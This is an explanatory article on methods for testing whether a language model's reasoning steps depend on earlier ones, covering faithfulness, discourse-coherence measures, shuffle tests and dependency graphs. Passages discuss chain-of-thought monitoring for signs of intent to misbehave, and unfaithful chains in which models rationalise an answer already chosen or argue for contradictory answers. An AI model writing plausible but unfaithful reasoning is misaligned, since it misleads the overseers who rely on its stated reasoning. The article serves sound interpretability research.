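# Testing whether a language model's reasoning steps depend on earlier ones: reordering and discourse-structure methods

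## What it means for one reasoning step to depend on another

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described it as a series of intermediate natural-language steps that lead to the output. They got models to produce these steps by including a few worked solutions in the prompt. Developers have since trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains without worked solutions in the prompt.

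Most chains of thought read like an argument, with each step building on the one before, but the model may not have reasoned in that order. Researchers test this by shuffling the steps, deleting or corrupting some of them, or changing an earlier step and having the model rewrite a later one. These tests detect different kinds of dependence, so it helps to distinguish the kinds before looking at results.

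### Two chains of five steps

A shop sells 12 red pens at $3 each and 8 blue pens at $5 each, with 10% off the total. Asked for the price, a model might write:

- Step 1: 12 × 3 = 36.
- Step 2: 8 × 5 = 40.
- Step 3: 36 + 40 = 76.
- Step 4: 10% of 76 is 7.60.
- Step 5: 76 − 7.60 = 68.40.

Step 3 depends on Steps 1 and 2, Step 4 depends on Step 3, and Step 5 depends on Steps 3 and 4. The five steps can be arranged in 120 orders. Only the order above and the same order with Steps 1 and 2 swapped put every step after the steps it depends on.

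Suppose a model is asked whether a film review is favourable, and it writes five observations. The reviewer praises the lead actor, finds the plot predictable, likes the music, thinks the film too long, and would happily see it again. Three points are for and two against, so the model answers "favourable". No observation uses any other, so all 120 orders are equally good. The answer still depends on the observations, because without the praise for the actor the tally would be two against two.

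ICAR's *Convergent — Linked — Serial*, an entry by a French linguistics laboratory, describes three argument structures. In a serial argument, one conclusion becomes a premise for the next. In a linked argument, several statements combine into a single argument. In a convergent argument, separate arguments support the same conclusion. Steps 1 and 2 of the pen chain are linked, since neither gives 76 by itself, and the chain is serial from Step 3 onwards. The three favourable remarks about the film are convergent. Only serial support fixes the order of the steps, because linked premises and convergent arguments can be rearranged.

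In real text, it can be unclear whether premises support a conclusion jointly or separately, as Yu (2025) notes in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*. For example, "The film runs three hours" and "this reviewer dislikes long films" could be two separate observations or two parts of one argument.

### How a model writes a chain

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing except the text carries information from one round to the next. (Models do store some intermediate values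 to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the text.)

Their analogy is a person working on a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they may add one word to the board. They would write down partial results, but they would also do some calculations in their head without recording them, and they might use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

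When the model reaches Step 3 of the pen chain, its context contains the results of Steps 1 and 2 (36 and 40) and the numbers from the question (12, 3, 8 and 5). It could add the two results, or it could ignore Steps 1 and 2 and work out both products again. Both methods produce the same line, so a reader can't tell from the text which one the model used.

### Why people read chains, and what faithfulness means

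Wei and colleagues hoped that the chain would be an "interpretable window" onto the model's behaviour, showing where the reasoning went wrong, though they left open how fully it could account for the underlying computation. This hope has since become part of safety practice. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend research into automated monitors that read a model's chain and flag signs of an intent to misbehave. They argue that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent computations has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The model therefore needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, but it may only tend to do so on easy ones, where monitoring is less reliable as a result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an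 industry body, makes a similar case while granting that chains need not reflect the internal computation perfectly.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. The definition comes from work on explanations in general. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that a judge trusts when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation that loses information, and it is always possible to find an input where it goes wrong.

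In a simple picture of faithful chain-of-thought reasoning, information flows from the question into the chain and from the chain into the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) contrasts this route with a shortcut in which information flows directly from the question to the answer and the chain has no effect. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the chain does not necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first. A model may already favour an answer and then write an argument for it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes models that answer Yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent-looking argument each time.

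Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with other properties of a chain. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish it from whether anyone can see the chain and whether a monitor can detect the behaviour it is looking for. Faithfulness also differs from correctness. If a model writes 12 × 3 = 35 and carries the error through to an answer of 67.50, the answer depends on the chain even though the chain is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) concludes that a monitor can be reading a faulty derivation even when the answer depended on it.

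### Three kinds of dependence

A later step textually depends on an earlier one if a reader would understand it as using the earlier one. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) gives a workable rule that a step depends on another only if it directly uses that step's conclusion as a premise. Step 5 of the pen chain therefore depends on Steps 3 and 4, but not directly on Step 1, because it uses the 36 from Step 1 only through the 76. A reader can judge this from the text alone, without access to the model. Discourse coherence, which makes a sequence of sentences read as one connected text, is also a property of the text.

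Step-to-step dependence concerns what the model writes. It holds when changing an earlier step changes the probability of a later one. For Step 3 and an altered Step 1, that means

P(s₃ | q, s₁, s₂) ≠ P(s₃ | q, s₁′, s₂),

where q is the question, s₁ to s₃ are the steps and the prime marks the alteration. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, use a yes-or-no version. They delete the earlier step, keep everything else up to the later step, and have the model write that later step again. If its meaning changes, it depended on the deleted step.

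Suppose someone changes Step 1 to read 12 × 3 = 35. A model that adds up the written results will now put 75 in Step 3, while one that works from the question will still put 76. The effect on Step 4 depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If the model rewrites everything after the change and follows the altered figure, Step 4 becomes 7.50. If the experimenter keeps Step 3 at 76, Step 4 will probably remain 7.60, because it takes its input from Step 3. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls the first the total effect of one sentence on another and the second the direct effect.

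Step-to-answer dependence means that changing a step changes the final answer or its probability. In this example, the answer depends on Step 1 if the 35 in that step changes the answer from 68.40 to 67.50.

It would be convenient if these came as a package, but any of them can hold alone.

The steps have only textual dependence if the model gets 68.40 directly from the question and writes the five lines to present it. The lines still use one another, but putting 35 in Step 1 changes neither Step 3 nor the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) calls steps "epiphenomenal" if they come after the model has settled on an answer and don't change that answer's probability.

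A reasoning step can depend on a throwaway remark that contains no premise. One of the problems that Levy and colleagues gave to their human readers is about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the model's reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed that sentence. Deleting an earlier line that restated the distances, which most people would take to be its source, did not, perhaps because the distance is also in the question. The remark plausibly nudged the model towards one way of setting out the problem, and on a sum this easy the answer could well be the same regardless.

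The film review example has only step-to-answer dependence. Each observation can come straight from the review, so deleting one need not change the next, and no observation is a premise for another. Deleting one can still reverse the verdict. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) scores a passage's importance by its effect on some later step or its effect on the answer, whichever is larger, because a passage may strongly affect one and barely affect the other.

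### Content and position

A step can matter because of its content or because of its position among the other steps. Deleting Step 1 or changing 36 to 35 alters the content of the chain. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoS* that such tests are hard to interpret, because if the answer changes, the model may have been relying on its reasoning, or it may just have reacted to a missing or false fact, as it might to a misleading hint. They instead reorder the steps without changing the wording of each one.

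Reordering can also change what a step means without changing its words. If the model had written Step 4 as "10% of that is 7.60", moving it to just after Step 1 would make "that" refer to 36, and the true statement would become false. "10% of 76 is 7.60" would stay true wherever it appeared. The more self-contained the steps are, the better a shuffle preserves their content.

A step's position includes whether it comes before or after the steps it uses, which is the part that bears on dependence, and where it falls in the whole sequence. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) examines whether some places in the sequence have disproportionate influence over the conclusion. If a model gave extra weight to whichever observation about the film came first, shuffling the list could change its verdict even though no observation builds on any other. Sensitivity to order alone therefore does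 not prove that the steps depend on one another.

### Shuffleable is not the same as filler

Whether a chain's steps can be shuffled and whether the chain is filler are separate questions, but people tend to combine them by asking whether earlier steps constrain later ones or the chain is just filler that could be shuffled without loss. A chain is shuffleable if the same steps serve equally well in another order. It is filler if its content contributes nothing to the answer, so that something empty could replace it, such as the rows of dots that Lanham and colleagues call "filler tokens". *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) separates the corresponding assumptions that every token contributes to the answer and that the steps have to come in sequence.

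The film list can be shuffled, but it is not filler. A chain can also be filler that the model doesn't need, yet lead it to a wrong answer when scrambled. For example, a model that can solve the pen problem without writing anything down still answers 68.40 when dots replace its chain. But if it is given the five lines scrambled, with "12 × 3 = 36" at the end, and has to answer immediately, it might well print 36, since the last number in a worked solution is usually the result.

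Redundancy is a further complication. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) includes a chain about a review with the words "very, very slow", in which line after line makes the same point: slow is bad, the tone is critical, the reviewer is dissatisfied. Removing any one of those lines would leave enough to support the verdict, but removing all of them might not. So a finding that no single step is necessary doesn't show that the whole chain is unnecessary.

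It also matters whether the model is writing the chain or reading it. While writing, the model has to get 36 and 40 from somewhere before it can print 76. Once all five lines exist, a model that only has to pick out the answer can find 68.40 wherever that line appears. Chen and colleagues call these stages generation and answer extraction, and the same chain could need a strict order during generation but not during extraction. Shuffling finished steps and then asking for the answer tests extraction. To find out whether Step 3 drew on Step 1, an experimenter has to change Step 1 before the model writes Step 3.

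## Choosing a coherence measure: what methods built for human text detect

Linguists and computer scientists were measuring the coherence of text long before language models wrote chains of thought. Their measures are the obvious tools for studying textual dependence because they need only the text. This is also their main limit, since two models that write the same five lines about the pens get the same score even if they reached 68.40 in different ways.

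The textbook chapter *Discourse Coherence* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) distinguishes local coherence, between nearby sentences, from global coherence, across a whole text, such as a folktale that follows the usual plot or a scientific paper that follows the usual layout. Its example of local incoherence is "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Nearby sentences can cohere because they are about the same people or things, because they are linked by a relation such as reason or contrast, or because they share vocabulary. Measures exist for each of these, and other measures use a language model's probabilities.

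### Entities: centering and the entity grid

Centering theory, which Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein set out in 1995, describes how a text keeps its focus on one entity or moves to another. It ranks the entities in a sentence by grammatical role, with the subject first, then the object, then everything else. The centre of a sentence is the highest-ranked entity from the previous sentence that the new one mentions again. There are four possible transitions, from most to least coherent:

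- Continue: the centre stays the same and is the top-ranked entity of the new sentence.
- Retain: the centre stays the same, but another entity ranks higher.
- Smooth shift: the centre changes, and the new centre ranks top.
- Rough shift: the centre changes, and another entity ranks higher.

If the previous sentence had no centre, the transition counts as keeping it.

We can apply this to the pen chain by reading each equals sign as "gives", so "36 + 40 = 76" becomes "36 plus 40 gives 76", with 36 as the subject and 76 as the object. Steps 1 and 2 share no number, so Step 2 has no centre. Step 3 has 40 as its centre but 36 as its subject, which makes it a Retain. The centre moves to 76 in Step 4 and to 7.60 in Step 5, and neither number is the subject of its step, so both are rough shifts. If we rewrite the film review as five sentences that all begin "The reviewer", every transition is a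 Continue in all 120 orders.

Centering therefore ranks a list of independent items above a derivation whose steps depend on one another. This isn't a flaw in centering, which is a theory of how people follow a topic, whereas a calculation produces a number, uses it and then turns to a different one.

Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, replaced the fixed ranking of transitions with patterns learned from text. Their entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. A cell contains S if the entity is a subject, O if it is an object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. This is the grid for the pen chain, with columns for the five results only:

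| | 36 | 40 | 76 | 7.60 | 68.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | O | – | – | – | – |
| Step 2 | – | O | – | – | – |
| Step 3 | S | X | O | – | – |
| Step 4 | – | – | X | O | – |
| Step 5 | – | – | S | X | O |

The transitions run down the columns. In the column for 40, an O is followed by an X because Step 2 produces the number and Step 3 uses it. Three of the grid's 20 transitions are of this type, [O X], so its frequency is 0.15. The frequencies of all the transition types together represent the text.

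Putting the steps in the order 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 leaves only one pair of adjacent steps with a number in common, and the frequency of [O X] falls to 0.05. The grid therefore detects the damage, but it also detects harmless changes. If Steps 1 and 2 are swapped, every step still comes after the steps it uses, yet [O X] falls to 0.10 because the step that introduces 40 is no longer next to the step that uses it.

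In the shuffle test, Barzilay and Lapata trained a program to rank an original text above a random shuffle of its sentences, then measured how often it did so on new pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The grid scored 87.2% on newspaper stories about earthquakes and 90.4% on official reports of aviation accidents.

The entity grid did much worse on a type of text it had not been trained on. It scored 67.0% when trained on earthquake stories and tested on accident reports, and 69.7% the other way round. Barzilay and Lapata suggest that transition frequencies reflect style and genre as well as coherence, so a grid trained on newspapers would be a poor measure of coherence in algebra.

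Repetition also made shuffled texts harder to detect. The accident reports mention the pilot and the airplane in sentence after sentence, so grids that recorded only whether an entity was present looked much the same for originals and shuffles. The program needed grammatical roles to do well. Mathematical traces often repeat their symbols even more. If x appears in every line of a solution, its column in the grid is full whatever order the lines are in.

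### Similarity and sentence order

A simpler measure compares the meanings of neighbouring sentences. It turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averages the cosine between neighbours:

coherence = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ cos(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁),

where n is the number of sentences and the sum runs from the first pair of neighbours to the last. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and lower when they are less alike. Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer proposed this measure in 1998. In Barzilay and Lapata's shuffle test it scored 81.0% on the earthquake stories and 87.3% on the accident reports, somewhat below the grid.

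The cosine of two sentences doesn't depend on which comes first, so reversing a text leaves its average score unchanged. This is a serious defect for reasoning, because the score can't detect a reversal of the pen chain, which makes every dependence run backwards.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) applies similarity scores to reasoning chains to help judge how far to trust an answer. One score compares consecutive steps. Another compares every pair of steps, so reordering them doesn't change the score as long as each step gets its own vector. A one-step chain has no neighbours to compare, and the software gives it the maximum score of 1. The paper acknowledges that this inflates the coherence of terse chains.

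Sentence-ordering models learn from examples which order sentences should go in. Jurafsky and Martin describe one by Xu and colleagues from 2019, the local coherence discriminator, which takes two sentences and returns a score. It is trained to score adjacent sentences higher than a sentence paired with a random one from the same document. If the random sentence came from a different document, the model could succeed by noticing a change of topic or style.

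Other models learn the order in which a genre usually covers its topics, which for earthquake stories might be the epicentre, the magnitude and then the damage. Barzilay and Lapata trained a model of this kind on earthquake stories. It scored 88.0% on earthquake stories but 31.7% on accident reports, which is worse than guessing. It had learned the usual order of topics in earthquake stories, and a model trained on worked solutions could likewise learn that they usually open by restating the problem and close with an answer.

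Putting a removed sentence back in its place or restoring the order of a whole text is harder for a model than telling an original text from a shuffled one. These harder tasks usually accept only the original order as correct, which is a problem when reasoning steps have several equally good orders.

### Relations: Rhetorical Structure Theory

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which Mann and Thompson developed in the 1980s, represents a text as a tree. A person or a program cuts the text into units of roughly a clause, joins neighbouring units by a relation, and keeps joining the results until one tree covers the whole text. In most relations one part, the nucleus, is more central to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "Kevin must be here. His car is parked outside", the first sentence is the nucleus and the second is a satellite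 that gives evidence for it. Some relations, such as a list, join several nuclei.

This is closer to textual dependence than counting entities is, but the two still differ. The conclusion that Kevin is present comes before its evidence, yet the text is coherent. A summary might leave out a satellite, but a calculation may depend on it, because the satellite may be the working that produced the result. A tree is also too simple for the pen chain, where Step 4 uses Step 3 and Step 5 uses both. Schemes designed for model traces, such as *ReasoningFlow* (2026), use graphs instead.

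Guz, Bateni and colleagues (2020), in *Neural RST-based Evaluation of Discourse Coherence*, tested how much RST helps in judging the coherence of ordinary writing. They used the Grammarly Corpus of Discourse Coherence (GCDC), which contains Yahoo answers, Yelp reviews, and emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's office. Human raters had labelled each text as low, medium or high in coherence. A parser produced an RST tree for each text, and a neural network combined the parts of the tree from the bottom up to predict the label.

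| Information given to the model | Accuracy on GCDC |
|---|---|
| None (always choose the commonest label) | 48.14% |
| Shape of the tree | 48.14% |
| Shape, nucleus and satellite | 49.20% |
| Shape, nucleus and satellite, relation names | 50.46% |
| All of these and the words | 53.04% |
| ParSeq, a network that reads the text without RST | 55.09% |
| ParSeq and RST together | 55.39% |

The shape of the tree was useless by itself, and all the RST information together added only 0.3 points to a model that already had the text as input. Guz and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because the parser made mistakes. Parsers have since improved. In *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing*, Maekawa, Hirao and colleagues (2024) got the best results at the time on three benchmark corpora by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 2. But according to *BeDiscovER* (2025),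 a benchmark of discourse understanding, it is still challenging to get a whole discourse graph from a model just by prompting it with raw text.

Annotators for the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) marked the relation between two stretches of text, often signalled by a connective such as "because" or "as a result", but did not build a tree above the pairs. Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, combined PDTB relations with entities. Their software links two sentences if they share a noun or refer to the same thing, or if a parser finds a relation between them. It then passes the sentences and links to a neural network in which each sentence can attend only to the other sentences and to its own links. In another version, they list the links in a prompt to Llama 3.1.

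They tested the network on GCDC, on stories written by GPT-3 (the CoheSentia corpus), and on essays by learners of English (TOEFL). With RoBERTa, a smaller language model, as the text encoder, the accuracies were:

| Corpus | Text only | With entities | With relations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCDC | 60.10% | 61.83% | 62.48% | 63.24% |
| CoheSentia | 60.64% | 63.13% | 63.74% | 66.24% |
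| TOEFL | 75.08% | 77.39% | 77.73% | 78.66% |

Using both entities and relations beat using either alone, so they evidently carry partly different information. The links also helped on unfamiliar material, raising accuracy from 47.48% to 53.82% when Liu and Strube trained a Llama-based version on the Enron emails and tested it on the rest of GCDC. These results are a good reason to measure both kinds of link in a reasoning trace, but the resulting score isn't reliable enough to judge a single trace, since even the best model disagreed with the human label on about a third of the GCDC texts. And although a language model wrote the CoheSentia stories, they contain no derivation to get right.

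### Surprisal

The surprisal of a word is −log₂ P(word | preceding text), where P is the probability a language model gives the word, so predictable words have low surprisal. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) averages surprisal over a stretch of text and checks whether the average is higher for an incoherent version than for a coherent one. The two versions can differ by much less than a reordering of all the sentences. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which course?*, describe the use of minimal pairs, which usually differ in a single feature, such as a connective.

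Some sentences are hard to predict in any context. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues used the difference

log P(sentence | preceding text) − log P(sentence),

which shows how much the preceding text helps. For Step 3 of the pen chain the difference should be large, because 36 and 40 have just appeared.

The formula resembles the definition of step-to-step dependence, but the probabilities belong to whichever model does the scoring. If a researcher scores one model's trace with another model, the result describes how predictable the trace is to the scorer. Even if the same model wrote the trace, removing all of the preceding text can't show which earlier step made the difference. (Confidence scores, which help to choose among several traces, also use a model's probabilities, but they estimate whether an answer is right.)

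Surprisal can also be low for reasons other than coherence. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied coherence illusions, in which an incoherent text seems coherent because a distracting word matches what comes next. In one of their Dutch stories, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent because she hasn't eaten an apple before, but the word "apple" has already occurred.

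Takmaz and colleagues compared four versions of each story in ten language models. Surprisal at the final "apple" was lowest when Megan had eaten an apple earlier and highest when the story had mentioned only pears. It fell in between when the story had mentioned an apple but she hadn't eaten it, so merely mentioning an apple made the incoherent ending more predictable. Human readers showed a similar effect in eye-tracking experiments, and surprisal from the two models compared with those data predicted how long people looked at the critical words.

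Self-correcting traces contain many results that are later rejected. Suppose a model writes "36 + 40 = 75. Wait, that's wrong, it's 76" and then takes 10% of 75. The last step uses the rejected number, but the earlier mention of 75 probably still lowers that step's surprisal. An entity grid has a similar weakness, because it records that 75 appears but not that it was rejected.

Takmaz and colleagues also switched off the models' attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words, and found that this changed surprisal more in some versions of the stories than in others. Experiments of this kind test a model only as it reads text that somebody else wrote.

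### What the shuffle test rewards

A high score on the shuffle test doesn't show that a model understands how a text fits together. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a version of RoBERTa on the test itself. After ten minutes, it scored 97.8% on Wall Street Journal articles. They concluded that it had most likely learned to recognise shuffling rather than to measure coherence.

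They proposed using only models that have never trained on shuffled text. Such a model can still take the test if it computes the likelihood of both versions and picks the less likely one as the shuffle. GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model, averaged 94.5% in this way. Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by moving blocks of consecutive sentences and keeping the order within each block:

| Sentences per block | People, news | GPT-2, news | GPT-2, legislation | GPT-2, Reddit | GPT-2, average |
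|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 94.5% | 53.8% | 77.9% |

People took about 40% longer over the larger blocks but remained accurate. GPT-2 was close to guessing on the Reddit stories.

A possible reason is that moving larger blocks leaves more joins between neighbouring sentences intact. In a text of 20 sentences, shuffling single sentences breaks nearly all 19 joins, while moving blocks of five breaks at most three. A model can do well on single-sentence shuffles by detecting local oddities, such as a "they" with no referent or an "on the other hand" with nothing to contrast. Larger blocks leave few of these, so the model has to recognise that whole passages are in the wrong places. A current model would probably beat GPT-2 on block shuffles, but any score that adds up evidence from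 each join will have less evidence to use as the blocks grow.

Reasoning traces contain many local cues to their order. If "Therefore, the answer is 68.40" appears in the second line, a model can tell that the trace was shuffled without checking the arithmetic. If the film review began its remarks with "First" and "Finally", a model could easily spot a shuffled version, although the order makes no difference to the verdict. An order that does break the reasoning can also be hard to spot. When a proof gives a lemma only after the argument that needs it, every paragraph may still read smoothly, and there may be only one odd join.

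### Equations, "wait" and backtracking

As of December 2026, no published study seems to apply centering, an entity grid, or an RST or PDTB parser directly to language models' reasoning traces, though several recent methods borrow parts of them. *TRACE* (2026) labels each sentence of a trace by its role in an argument, using a scheme based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's, and scores the transitions between labels. This resembles the entity grid, but with sentence roles in place of noun roles. However, the label transitions can't show whether a conclusion uses the premise just before it or a different one.

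*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) scores traces by their wording alone, using features such as whether expressions of uncertainty become more frequent as the trace goes on. It starts from the observation that correct traces tend to settle. These features may help predict whether an answer is right, but a model can write in a settled tone even when its steps don't use one another. *MT-PingEval* (2026) turns centering transitions into a single score for conversations between models, and finds that the score varies with the game they are playing. Researchers applying centering to traces would therefore do better to compare traces for the same problem than traces for different tasks, such as algebra and film reviews.

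Tracking entities should still be useful in mathematics, as long as the entities are quantities rather than strings of characters. If the red pens had also cost $40 in total, matching by characters would put both subtotals in one column. It would also treat "76" and "the total" as unrelated. Barzilay and Lapata worked out what each expression referred to before they shuffled a text, because the software for this was close to random on shuffled sentences. The same precaution makes sense for a trace that contains pronouns, as in "this gives" or "divide that by 10".

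Connectives such as "so" and "because" should still work fairly well in model reasoning as signs of what the text presents as a reason. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) uses ten categories of connectives, including condition, contrast and cause, to find pivotal points in reasoning chains, but it has no category for correction. "Wait" can introduce a check that confirms the previous line, a repair to it, or a new approach, and which of these it introduces affects what later steps may use. A parser trained on newspapers will have had few examples of any of these uses in its training data.

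Measures built for human text are most likely to mislead when a model backtracks. To correct an error, a model may return to a number from forty lines earlier, which a measure that compares neighbouring sentences scores as an abrupt change of subject. The same measure gives nearly perfect similarity when a model repeats one line in a loop.

Good reasoning traces may also spread information differently from good prose. The uniform information density (UID) hypothesis in psycholinguistics holds that people communicate best when they spread information evenly. *Revisiting the UID Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) measures information density step by step on hard mathematics problems and finds that uneven traces are more often successful. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes the unevenness to the phases of problem solving, and finds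 that only smoothness from one step to the next is a reliable sign of coherence. A measure that penalises changes in information density between exploring a problem and working out the answer could therefore give better reasoning a lower score.

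## Mapping the discourse structure of a reasoning trace

A coherence measure usually reduces a text to one score. A dependency graph is more specific, because it shows which steps use which. Each step is a node, and an arrow runs from it to every later step that uses it. This is the graph of the pen chain:

```
      ┌───────────┐
      │           ↓
1 ──→ 3 ──→ 4 ──→ 5
      ↑
2 ────┘
```

Step 5 uses Step 1 only indirectly, so no arrow runs from Step 1 to Step 5. The film review has a flatter graph. Each of the five observations has an arrow to the verdict, and no arrows connect the observations.

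To map a longer trace, researchers split it into steps, label each step's role (such as a calculation, a plan or a check), and draw arrows from premises to the steps that use them. They then measure how closely two annotators agree when they map the same trace separately. Annotators draw the arrows by reading the trace, so the arrows show only textual dependence.

### Cutting the trace into steps

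If a model has numbered its own steps, the simplest policy is to keep them. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to explanations, instructs a language model to do this, and to count each inference as a step if the chain has no divisions.

Most researchers split a reasoning trace into steps at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and doesn't change the text. A language model asked to mark the steps might place the boundaries differently on a second run or alter the text while copying it. *Reasoning Jury* therefore splits at blank lines, but only those that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This works better for code and long algebraic derivations.

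There is little evidence that blank lines divide a reasoning trace in the right places. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* defends their use by citing PRM800K, a large collection of model solutions that people annotated line by line, in which the breaks often seem to match changes of subgoal. The paper acknowledges that few researchers have tested the assumption directly.

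When each paragraph is one step, the graph can't show arrows between sentences in the same paragraph. If a model wrote the whole pen chain as one paragraph, its graph would have one node and no arrows. A paragraph containing "36 + 40 = 75. Wait, that's wrong, it's 76" would hide both the error and the correction, whereas splitting it into sentences puts them in separate steps. Even a sentence can be too large to be one step. *ReasoningFlow* treats a sentence as one step unless its clauses do different jobs, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", which contains a result and a plan to verify it.

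Dividing a trace into smaller steps creates more work, because n steps have n(n − 1)/2 pairs that an arrow might join. The pen chain has 10 pairs, but a trace of 456 steps has over 100,000. Small steps can also break one inference into pieces that mean little on their own. *StepWiser* (2025) avoids this by grouping consecutive lines that serve a single purpose, such as setting up an equation.

Another option is to split a trace at words such as "However", "Wait" and "Therefore". Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, merging any piece shorter than 100 characters with the next one. In 545 traces, 91.5% of the resulting steps matched those that GPT-5 Mini marked, and nearly all the others were too long. They had also tried grouping sentences by meaning, but the boundaries often followed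 sentence length and stock phrases instead of the reasoning.

Banfi and colleagues call segmentation "underdetermined", and *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that definitions of a step vary with the model, the problem and the research goal. Sentences are probably the best default unit for studying dependence, with a sentence split further when one clause reports a result and another does something else. Lines are good enough when a model writes one calculation per line.

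### Deciding which steps are premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Let F(s | P) be 1 if a checker can verify step s from the set P, and 0 if not. Then P is the set of premises when

F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

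They call a chain with these arrows a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. For Step 3 of the pen chain, the premises are Steps 1 and 2, which the checker needs only to verify that 36 and 40 are the right numbers to add. It can check the arithmetic, 36 + 40 = 76, without any premises.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways of getting a language model to find premises. They asked for all the premises of a step at once, or they went through the earlier steps and asked about each separately. On correct solutions to school mathematics problems, GPT-4o gave these results:

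| Question to the model | Share of true premises it found (recall) | Share of its answers that were premises (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| All premises at once | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| One earlier step at a time | 99.0% | 75.3% |

When GPT-4o judged one pair at a time, it often counted indirect premises, as if Step 1 of the pen chain were a premise of Step 5. Its precision was also lower on harder mathematics, falling to 69.4% on competition problems even when it was asked for all premises at once. The reference answers came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with o1-preview's choice of premises in four.

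Arrows like these make it easier to trace the consequences of a mistake. If Step 1 wrongly gives 35, then "35 + 40 = 75" in Step 3 is correct arithmetic based on a false premise. In wrong solutions to the school problems, Llama 3.1 70B correctly classified 12% of such inherited errors when it had the full text and no arrows. The figure rose to 57.5% when the model drew the arrows itself, because a program could then follow them from a faulty step to the steps that used it.

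However, premises cover only part of a long trace. Sentences like "Let me double-check" and "Maybe I should try another method" aren't premises for anything, but a map without them wouldn't show why the model changed direction.

### From RST trees to ReasoningFlow

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) has more relations than premise and conclusion, but its trees join only neighbouring stretches of text. Suppose the model discounts each colour of pen separately. It writes the red subtotal (36), the blue subtotal (40), the discounted red subtotal (32.40), the discounted blue subtotal (36), and the sum (68.40). The arrow from the first line to the third crosses the one from the second to the fourth, so no RST tree can contain both.

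Such crossings are common in reasoning traces. *ReasoningFlow* estimates that its graphs would lose about 42.6% of their arrows under RST's ban on crossings. The ban applies to classic RST, but *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), a study of structural reasoning, notes that a newer version, enhanced RST, allows crossing links and several relations at once.

RST is also hard to apply to reasoning traces because it was developed to describe finished prose, where writers seldom leave in their checks and false starts. It has no relation for verifying a step or for abandoning one plan for another.

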